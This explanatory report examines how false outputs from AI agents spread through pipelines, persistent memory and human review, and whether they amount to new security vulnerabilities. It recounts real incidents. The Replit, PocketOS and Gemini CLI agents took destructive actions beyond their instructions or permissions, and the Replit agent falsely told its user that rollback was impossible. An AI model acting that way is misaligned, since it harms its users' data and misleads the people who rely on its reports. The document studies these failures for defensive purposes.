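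The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the responsible step in 41.1% of the flawed runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Tool-use errors were the hardest to trace. The five commercial models found only 11.6% of them on average, perhaps because a wrong tool call can look reasonable unless one knows the state of the files or records it acted on. Longer runs were also harder. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and 23.9% of runs with eleven or more. Reading the run one step at a time raised its overall rate from 32.7% to 42.7% but used more than three times as many tokens.

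Newer models would probably score higher. Ordinary runs may also be easier, because Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four models agreed. *AgentHallu* is weak evidence that early errors dominate later failures, though Singh and Pawar cite it as confirmation. When fixing any one of several steps would have corrected the answer, the paper's definition always attributes the failure to the earliest.

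### Do more agents multiply errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with equal computing budgets. It is often cited as reporting that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that a central coordinator reduces this to 4.4 times. By the paper's definitions, these numbers estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. They are easy to mistake for failure rates, and the paper's introduction describes them as errors that cascade to the final output.

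The two figures can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed 53% of the tasks and no team could fail even twice as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) nevertheless compares them with its own theorem that n independent agents fail at most n times as often as one. By that theorem, a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents, and the teams in the main experiments had no more than four.

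The actual failure rates were much closer together. Independent agents failed 63% of the tasks, about 1.2 times the rate of a single agent, and teams with a coordinator failed about as often as a single agent. The independent agents worked in parallel without reading each other's work, and the software joined their outputs without comparing them, so this result doesn't show what happens to a false statement when one agent passes it to the next.

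Kim and colleagues also found that factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% when a coordinator or other agents checked the work, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where the answers are mostly numbers. Without such checks, errors rose by 4.6%. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than single agents at financial analysis, because different agents could research filings, news and operations at the same time. But on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each action depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues attribute this mainly to the effort that agents spent on coordination. Their measure of error amplification did not significantly predict success once they controlled for other factors.

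Cemri, Pan and colleagues looked more directly at the causes of failure in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), which sorts failures into 14 types using a classification called MAST. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven systems and has three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same classification and attributes 44.2% of failures to design, 32.3% to misalignment and 23.5% to checking. Many of these failures have little to do with false statements. For example, 12.4% involve an agent that doesn't recognise when its task is finished. Missing or incomplete checks account for 8.2%, and checks that approved a wrong result for 9.1%.

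According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all these failures, because even capable individuals fail in a badly organised group. The models in their data are now old, and a newer one may well follow instructions better. But a writer agent that uses a newer model still can't check a cost figure against the filing if the pipeline never provides it.

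MAST mostly describes agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failure types for agents that each hold private information. In one type, an agent acts on corroboration that nobody has checked, and in another, an agent detects a problem but nothing is done about it. Singh and Pawar's final check is a clear case of the second type, since it compared the report with the true figures and the errors still stayed in.

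### Falsehoods saved in memory

In all these experiments, the falsehood lasted no longer than the run. But many agents have memory that lasts across sessions. The software around the model saves notes in a file or database, because the model itself retains nothing between sessions. When a new session begins, the software looks for notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input.

Suppose the accounts agent ends a session by saving the note "Norwell Packaging is the old name of Norwell Paper." A month later, an invoice arrives from Norwell Packaging. The software searches the memory for "Norwell", finds the note and adds it to the model's input with the invoice. The note doesn't indicate whether it came from a contract or a guess, and the reasoning trace that might have shown this is no longer in the input. The agent pays the invoice into Norwell Paper's account and saves a second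 note that it has paid Norwell Packaging "to the usual account".

The next session starts with two notes that appear to support each other, although the second was derived from the first. If the bookkeeper finds the mistake and deletes the first note, the second remains. Other agents may also have read the first note and copied it into their own records. These agents are what Sculley and colleagues called undeclared consumers.

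A saved falsehood also has more chances to do harm than one in a single pipeline. If each session that reads the note has a 10% chance of correcting it, an average of nine sessions will rely on it before one corrects it. The real chance of correction may be far lower, because each session reads the same note with the same model and has no new reason to doubt it.

The invented package name react-codeshift persisted in a similar way, although people spread it by copying skill files from project to project.

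There is less evidence about memory that agents write for themselves. One of Mishra's categories covers false material that corrupts an agent's memory, and CHARM caught 87.8% of the planted errors in the tests for that category. In those tests, false documents were planted in the collection that the agent searched, and each was tracked through a single run, not into later sessions. Singh and Pawar recommend checking a statement before an agent saves it, because every future agent that reads the memory will receive it, but they did not test this. The check would be easiest before saving, while the agent still has the letter the statement came from. A later session could repeat the check only if the saved note identified the letter.

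## When have false outputs led to harmful actions, and why did nobody stop them?

In most of the pipeline experiments, researchers planted the errors and nobody lost anything. But agents have destroyed real data with no attacker involved, and several of the people affected have published detailed accounts.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs web applications from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had been using it for nine days when the agent deleted his application's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and by SaaStr's count the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

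Before the deletion, some of the agent's queries had returned no data. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked at the empty results (Fortune, 2025). This is poor evidence of the cause, because a model generates such an explanation after the event. The agent may have taken the empty results to mean that there was nothing to lose, but nobody has established this. The missing safeguard was a separate development database, which Lemkin had assumed existed. Replit used a single database for development and for the live application, so a command run during development reached the live records.

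A better-documented falsehood came after the deletion, when the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. According to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*, Lemkin then found that the rollback worked. SaaStr calls the false claim a lie, but its own account suggests a simpler explanation, that the agent may have guessed because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

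The Stack said Lemkin had accepted the claim too easily. Lemkin partly agreed, telling Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones.

### Gemini CLI's lost files

In the same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in. It proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded.

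If a destination folder doesn't exist, a command to move a file into it may rename the file to the folder's name instead. The next file then gets the same name and replaces the first. This would explain why, according to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI*, the moves overwrote all but one file. If so, the error of treating the folder as real did no damage until the second move, and listing the folder's contents before then would have exposed it.

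The agent eventually detected that something was wrong. In its last message, it wrote that the files had gone to "an unknown location", as quoted in a discussion of *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, which Gupta posted under the username anuraag2601. That was probably false too, since overwritten files no longer exist. Gupta reportedly could not recover them.

### An approved deletion at DataTalks.Club

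Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, lost a database in early 2026 after approving the command that deleted it. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes whatever is on that list.

Grigorev described the sequence in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* He was setting up a second project on a new laptop with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he wanted to save money by sharing some infrastructure. His state file was still on the old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and planned to create about a hundred new ones. He had expected five or six. He had turned off the agent's permission requests, and it was already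 creating the resources when he noticed.

Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to show him a list before deleting only the new duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the real state file from the old computer, and the agent unpacked it into the folder it was using. Terraform's state file now listed the live system. The agent suggested running "destroy" instead of deleting the duplicates one by one, and Grigorev agreed, still thinking that the file listed only duplicates.

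Human approval gave no protection here because the person approving the command had the same mistaken view of the system. Nobody has shown that the agent stated anything false, and Grigorev doesn't blame it. He wrote that he "over-relied on the AI agent", and later told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, that he hoped others would learn from his mistakes.

The command also deleted the nightly backups, which Grigorev had expected to survive. Amazon's cloud service had kept a hidden copy, but he had to buy a more expensive support plan to report the problem, and the copy took another 24 hours to become available.

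### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It sent the command using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume contained the live database, which was deleted in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* by PocketOS's founder, Crane.

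When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and had not checked. Like the Replit agent's explanation, this one came after the event, but it is more credible because it fits the task the agent was doing. The agent already had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

Crane put most of the blame on Railway, whose interface carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. He had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete storage. Abdelwahab concedes in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on the company's website but no time to undo one if a program sent the command. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower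 ones existed but that the company hadn't made the choice obvious.

Others thought PocketOS had given the agent too much access. According to ACS, Crane replied that the agent had found the token by itself. But he also acknowledged, in an article collected by the AI Incident Database, that keeping a production key on the computer was a mistake.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data and extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs.

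### When a person carries out the advice

A false statement can do similar damage when a person acts on it. In March 2026 a Meta engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without approval, and an employee followed it. The advice was wrong, and for almost two hours employees had access to company and user data they were not authorised to see, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

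Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only answered a question. It added that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had done further checks. A notice under the answer identified it as automated, so such warnings are evidently not enough to make readers check the advice.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week that month, including a six-hour outage. Amazon says only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company maintains that the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one person's mistake have too broad an effect.

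The *Financial Times* saw an internal Amazon document that named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and a later version that left this out. According to Fortune (2026), the newspaper also reported a plan to have senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement. Last Week in AWS considers Amazon's defence weak because the company admits that bad advice from an AI tool reached a live system with too little in place to contain it.

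The advice and the lack of containment could both have been causes. Whether the tool hallucinated is less certain. If it accurately repeated the wiki, *HalluLens* would probably not count the answer as a hallucination, even though the outcome for the engineer was the same.

### What a list of accidents leaves out

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. We can't calculate from this count how often agents cause accidents, because nobody knows how many comparable tasks ended without one. We also can't tell from it whether agents delete more databases than people do.

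Cases also tend to become well known because they are dramatic. An agent reportedly wiped a finished season of a Swedish television programme in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*, and that would have made the news whatever the cause. Errors that someone catches in time rarely make the news. For example, David Loker of the code review company CodeRabbit told Nolan about generated code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's systems, and would have brought down its database if released.

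Some striking cases have weak sources. In September 2026 a developer wrote that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* traces the story to a Reddit post that no longer exists. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent was told to change only a test copy but misread a Windows directory junction, a link that makes one folder appear inside another. If the post was accurate, this is a clear case of a false belief leading to a harmful action.

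Recovery often depended on luck. In November 2026, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, while renumbering pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Baude got them back because Dropbox had kept earlier versions. Other actions can't be reversed from a backup, and Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives the example of an email that the wrong person has already read.

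### Why people accept wrong output

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can make people miss a problem the machine does not report, or follow wrong advice when they have better evidence in front of them.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with the help of a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the gauges were accurate.

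Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for breast scans, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

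Training people to use AI does not remove the effect either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed such training. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% on diagnosis, against 85% for those who got only correct advice. Since both groups had advice, the experiment can't show whether doctors would have done better without any.

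Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people for *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Participants solved reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set to give right or wrong answers. Their accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

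The form of an answer also affects how much people rely on it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 people to answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A fluent, consistent explanation without sources can therefore lead a reviewer to accept a wrong answer, and agents can easily produce such explanations.

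All these participants knew they were supposed to be making a judgement, and they had only a few to make. A clerk who approves 200 changes to supplier records a day may see no error for months. Each correct change makes the next check seem less necessary, so the clerk may be least attentive when an error appears. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that some people rely on AI so heavily that they have stopped reviewing code.

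### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have filed briefs containing many citations that AI models invented, even though anyone with access to a case database can look up a citation.

*Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, shows how a false AI output can pass between people much as it passes between agents. In 2025 a lawyer used AI tools to draft an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who put its citations into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked them. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the decisions did not exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of the case, discovered the problem only when he found the brief persuasive and looked up the decisions to learn more. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

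Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It had passed 1,000 entries by spring 2026. Many involve people representing themselves, who had no colleague to check their work. The database includes only inventions that a court noticed and mentioned in a decision, so it can't show how many went undetected or what share of filings contain one.

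### Deloitte's refunded report

More layers of review don't help if every reviewer assumes that someone else has checked the references. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report, on an automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations, cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

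Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem because the report credited a colleague with a book outside that colleague's field. A reader who didn't know the colleague's field would have seen a normal reference to a real professor. Neither the firm that wrote the report nor the department that accepted it had caught the faulty references.

In October, Deloitte published a corrected version disclosing that the firm had used OpenAI's GPT-4o for part of the work, and it refunded the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte did not say that the model had caused the errors. The department maintained that the report's substance and recommendations were unchanged. Even if that is right, anyone relying on the report must now decide which of its other claims to recheck.

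### False reports to curl

The volunteers who maintain curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, did check the security reports they received, but they struggled with the time this took. From 2019 the project paid rewards for reports of security flaws, and people began to submit reports written by models about flaws that did not exist. One report in May 2025 described an attack on a function that was not in curl's code.

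Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, reported in *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's submissions looked like worthless AI output, and only about 5% of all submissions described a real vulnerability. Three or four people typically examined each report, for half an hour to three hours. If three people spend an hour each on a report and one report in 20 is real, finding one real flaw takes 60 hours of work. Generating a false report may take only a few minutes.

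Reviewers can't save this time by rejecting everything that looks machine-made, because real and false reports can look alike until somebody reads the code. In the autumn of 2025, another researcher sent curl a long list of possible faults found with AI tools, and the maintainers fixed dozens of real bugs as a result.

Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for careless submissions. By that spring, Stenberg said that worthless reports had largely disappeared and that good ones, many of them written with AI, were arriving faster than ever. The change in rewards may have helped, but better models probably did too, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The maintainers still have to verify each report, and they now more often find a flaw they need to fix.

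## Are these new kinds of vulnerability or old ones with a new cause?

Companies lost money to runaway automation long before they gave language models tools. On August 1, 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in its own trading software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, published a detailed account in 2013.

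Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In July 2012, Knight prepared the program for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. The function was supposed to keep sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

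A technician installed the new code on only seven of the program's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading began, the flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth server, which still had the old code. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders to the market and made more than 4 million trades.

Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight did not use such messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. The SEC found that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the program with the orders that had come in, a check that would have been a verification gate.

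The steps after the misread flag did not malfunction in any new way, much as the payment agent made no error of its own when it relied on the merged Norwell records. Errors that spread through automated steps are therefore an old problem. If hallucinations create a new kind of vulnerability, it must be because a model's errors differ from ordinary bugs.

### A bug and a model's error compared

Engineers could trace Knight Capital's loss to an old function, a reused flag and a server without the new code. They can't trace a model's false statement to a specific fault in the same way, because it comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and the same numbers produce the model's correct answers. But the software that acts on the statement is ordinary code. If an agent installs whatever package name the model writes, an engineer can find the line that does so.

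Knight's fault would have recurred whenever an order with that flag reached the eighth server. A model, however, may answer the same question differently each time, and turning off random token selection does not fully prevent this. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times with randomness off and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic.

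Ordinary programs can be unpredictable too. A race condition is a fault that appears only when two processes run in a certain order. One disabled the alarms at an Ohio power company before the blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people. And some model errors recur very reliably. In tests by Spracklen and colleagues, some made-up package names appeared in all ten repeated runs.

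A successful test usually proves less about a model than about a conventional program. If a program without random elements handles an input correctly, it should do so again as long as nobody changes the code or its surroundings. A model's correct answer is only one sample. After n correct answers in a row, the highest error rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

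which is roughly 3/n. Three hundred correct answers therefore can't rule out an error rate of 1%, and they cover only that wording of the question.

A developer can fix a bug by changing the code, add a test so that it doesn't return, and send users the new version, but nobody can delete a single invented name from a model this way. Further training may remove the name but can also change unrelated answers, and in Spracklen and colleagues' experiment it halved one model's programming score. A filter on the model's output is quicker to add, but it fixes the surrounding software rather than the model.

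Security engineers use CVE numbers to identify individual flaws in particular products and MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) to classify types of flaw. A missing permission check fits this system well. A model's tendency to invent names is harder to divide into individual flaws, because the CVE Program generally gives separate numbers to flaws that developers can fix separately. Knight's fault would not have received a number because it was in the company's private software. The lack of a CVE number is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is new.

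The SEC held Knight responsible, not the technician, and fined it $12 million for inadequate safeguards. Responsibility for an agent's error is less settled because one company may supply the model, another the agent and a third the records it changes. In an early ruling on a chatbot, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but it followed the same principle as the SEC, that a company is responsible for the automated systems it uses.

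### Three tests of novelty

A vulnerability can be new in its cause, in how attackers can exploit it, or in the defences it requires. The three routes from error to harm differ on these criteria.

| | New cause? | New means of exploitation? | New defences needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifiers | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Flawed generated code | Yes | No | No |
| Propagated falsehoods | Partly | Not shown | Partly |

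The first column matters least to an attacker and more to developers who want to prevent the next such flaw.

### Invented names and older tricks

Typosquatting is the closest precedent for slopsquatting. In 2016 Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, published more than 200 harmless packages under misspelled or misleading names in three registries, and over 17,000 computers ran his code. Some of the packages had the correctly spelled names of modules that already come with Python, which programmers tried to install separately. These programmers were asking for a plausible package that did not need to exist, which is very close to what models do now.

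Dependency confusion, the technique behind the August 2026 campaign against T-Bank, is another precedent. Security researcher Alex Birsan made it famous in 2021. He found the names of private packages in files that companies had exposed, published his own packages under those names, and got his code to run inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft.

Birsan's work also weakens the argument that hallucinations are a new kind of vulnerability because there is no line of code to patch. Microsoft issued a CVE number for dependency confusion, CVE-2021-24105, even though the software was fetching packages as designed. It described the cause as a design flaw in package managers that customers could address only by changing their settings. So a vulnerability in how people combine working tools could get an official number before the term "slopsquatting" existed.

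The better argument for novelty is that attackers can observe a model's errors in advance, because the public can use the same models as the victims. Birsan needed to learn each company's private names. A typosquatter needs no information from the victim, but has to guess which slips many different people will make. MITRE's *Discover LLM Hallucinations*, an entry in its ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, adds that a hallucination found in one model may also affect users of others. Churilov's 104 package names shared across models support this.

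Package names invented by AI make an old trick easier to plan, but they don't change what happens after an attacker registers a name. They can also evade a common check for typosquatting, which looks for new packages whose names closely resemble popular ones. Few of the invented Python names in Spracklen and colleagues' study were that similar, so this check would miss most of them. A rule that lets a company's computers install only approved packages avoids this weakness, because it applies regardless of why the wrong name was requested.

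### The agent as a confused deputy

An agent that opens an attacker's page and follows the instructions on it resembles the "confused deputy" that the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, at the time-sharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing file. A user who had no permission to change the billing file named it as the destination for some of the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

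The compiler could write files correctly, but it used its own permission for the directory to carry out the user's instruction. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats from a non-profit best known for its lists of software risks, also uses the term "confused deputy" for an agent that has more privileges than its user and is "tricked into performing unauthorized actions". OWASP's guide to scoring agent vulnerabilities cites the 1988 paper and describes a version with two agents, in which one that isn't allowed to read certain data asks a more privileged one to fetch it.

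Hardy's account explains most of what went wrong after the coding assistants in the HalluSquatting tests downloaded the wrong project. They used their owner's permissions to carry out somebody else's instructions. The account doesn't explain why they downloaded the wrong project, because the assistants supplied the address themselves, while the name of the billing file in Hardy's case came from the user.

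The agent at PocketOS guessed wrongly what its deletion would affect, and nobody had tricked it. Hardy's remedy of tying each permission to the purpose for which it was granted would still have helped, because the token the agent used was for managing web domains. An old defence can therefore limit the damage from a hallucination even when the accident differs from the attack it was designed to stop.

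### Old flaws in generated code

The invoice page that shows one supplier's invoices to another is a clear case of CWE-639, MITRE's entry for programs that let a user reach someone else's records by changing an identifier. The unsafe YAML import that Kimi-K3 wrote belongs under CWE-502, which covers programs that rebuild objects from untrusted data. Both entries are much older than coding agents. Attackers exploit these flaws and developers repair them in the same way whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

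One model can write the same flaw into thousands of unrelated programs, which is the argument for calling this vulnerability new, but shared code has long had the same effect. In 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a free logging library, exposed a very large number of products at once. Developers could install a corrected Log4j, but they have to repair each copy of insecure code separately when it comes from a website or a model. A better model will not correct programs that an older one has already written. Generated code is therefore harder to clean up than a faulty library, but no harder than code that people copied by hand.

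### Falsehoods that pass every format check

Programmers have known for decades that they should check everything that enters a program from outside. In an SQL injection attack, somebody types a database command into a form field meant for a name, and a program that doesn't check the input runs the command. An agent that uses a model's output without checking it breaks the same rule, so one can reasonably describe propagated falsehoods as unchecked input from an unusual source.

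This description is limited because most input checks examine only a value's format, so Norwell Paper's account number would pass even if it were entered in Norwell Packaging's record. Businesses had the same problem when clerks typed the numbers, and accountants dealt with it by comparing records from independent sources. A company can check an agent's output the same way, as long as it is a number in a known field.

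Prose is harder to reconcile than numbers, because a remark like the one about "cost headwinds" in Singh and Pawar's pipeline contains no figure to compare. Human analysts also write such remarks, but conventional programs seldom turn a number into an explanation and pass that explanation to the next program as input. This is the strongest reason to think that propagated falsehoods need some new defences.

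It is much less clear that attackers have gained a new way to exploit these systems. An outsider can plant a false figure in a document without relying on hallucination. To exploit a hallucination, the outsider would have to predict what the model will invent partway through a pipeline and benefit from the result. The official categories do not show that anyone has done this.

### OWASP's categories

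OWASP's threat guide, last revised in December 2025, contains the category closest to this subject, Cascading Hallucination Attacks (T5). The guide introduces its threats as "either new or agentic variations of existing threats", without specifying which are new.

The guide describes T5 in two ways. In one passage, a cascade begins when an agent "generates inaccurate information" and its memory, its tools or other agents then reinforce it. For example, an agent mistakes a suspicious financial transaction for a legitimate one, and other agents then approve it. This requires no attacker. The formal entry instead defines T5 as attacks that "exploit an AI's tendency to generate contextually plausible but false information".

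The guide's formal entry for T5 gives four scenarios, none of which refers to a recorded incident. In all four, an attacker plants the falsehood, which may be false product details, nonexistent addresses for software services, a false treatment guideline or false exchange rates. The scenarios are hard to tell apart from memory poisoning, which the guide treats as a separate category. In one T5 scenario, an attacker feeds a sales agent false product details that build up in its long-term memory. The attacker in a memory poisoning scenario puts false refund policies into the memory that customer service agents share, and neither attack requires a model to invent anything.

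The guide describes a real accident in which, by its account, the Replit agent hallucinated a fake database and deleted the actual one, but lists it under supply chain attacks. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of OWASP slides on NIST's website, puts the same incident under "rogue agents". Both classifications are OWASP's, although NIST hosts the slides. Neither fits well, because nobody had tampered with a component from one of Replit's suppliers, and nobody has established that the agent was pursuing its own aims.

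OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a shorter list from the same month, has no separate entry for hallucinations. The nearest entry is Cascading Failures (ASI08), in which, in Sotiropoulos's words, "a single fault or malicious event propagates across interlinked agents". Adversa AI's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, a guide from a security company, explains that the category concerns how a fault spreads, whatever started it. Knight's loss would fit the quoted definition if it covered servers as well as agents.

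This broader definition makes more sense than T5, because the same containment can help whether the original fault was a hallucination, a bug or a forged message. But the evidence for it is thin. The slides give the example of a security agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, leading other agents to shut down a network, but they present no case in which this happened. They also use almost the same sentences, about attackers who insert misleading content, to explain how both cascading failures and memory poisoning work.

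In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced a list of ten risk categories and wrote, "These are not theoretical risks". Their post names an example for six of the categories, but none for Cascading Failures. OWASP's scoring guide gives five examples of cascading failures, written in the past tense as though they had happened. In one, a compromised customer service agent corrupts data and causes other agents at a lender to repeat failed checks until they overload the core systems. None of the five examples names an organisation or a date, and all begin with an attacker.

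The scoring guide gives the clearest definition of the accidental version, which it calls Hallucination Propagation. This occurs when other agents or systems treat one agent's hallucinated or incorrect output "as legitimate input". According to the guide, this may happen by accident or an adversary may induce it. Yet the guide puts this risk in a category defined as the effects of "a security compromise in one AI agent". An agent that errs by accident has not been compromised in the usual sense, so the category's definition excludes some of the cases listed under it.

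### What OWASP's incident records add

OWASP has better evidence for Misinformation, an entry in its separate Top 10 for applications built on language models. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* calls false but credible output "a core vulnerability for applications relying on these models" and cites real cases, including Air Canada's chatbot and invented court decisions. Its two longer scenarios, slopsquatting and a medical chatbot whose bad advice harms patients, are hypothetical. In the second, "there is no need for an active attacker".

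The medical chatbot's error would meet the CVE Program's narrower definition of a vulnerability only if someone could exploit it. OWASP's lists help developers decide which risks to work on first, so using "vulnerability" loosely does less harm there than in a catalogue of individual flaws such as CVE.

The 2026 edition, published in August, extends the Misinformation entry to agents (OWASP, 2026). The entry now covers incorrect, unsupported or misleading output credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP also compared its experts' votes with incident records for the first time. It collected 7,714 records, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and gave the records a quarter of the weight in the ranking.

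Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that experts ranked Misinformation near the bottom of the list, while incident records placed it near the top, the widest such gap of any entry. It rose from ninth place to seventh. Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on the records alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to block prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but incident counts can't show whether a risk is well defended or overrated.

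The result for Misinformation also depends on what counts as an incident. According to ReversingLabs (2026), the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. A database of harms can include a chatbot's bad advice or a lawyer's invented citation, neither of which would qualify for a CVE number. The records are good evidence that false output causes trouble more often than security experts assumed, but they don't show how often an attacker was involved or how often an error passed through several agents.

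### MITRE and NIST

MITRE separates the weakness in a product from the attacker's actions. Its entry for CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, describes a product that uses a generative model but "does not validate or insufficiently validates the outputs". The fault is therefore in the product, which relies on the model's output without adequate checks. This matches the view that the failure is in the surrounding workflow, and it gives a developer something to repair.

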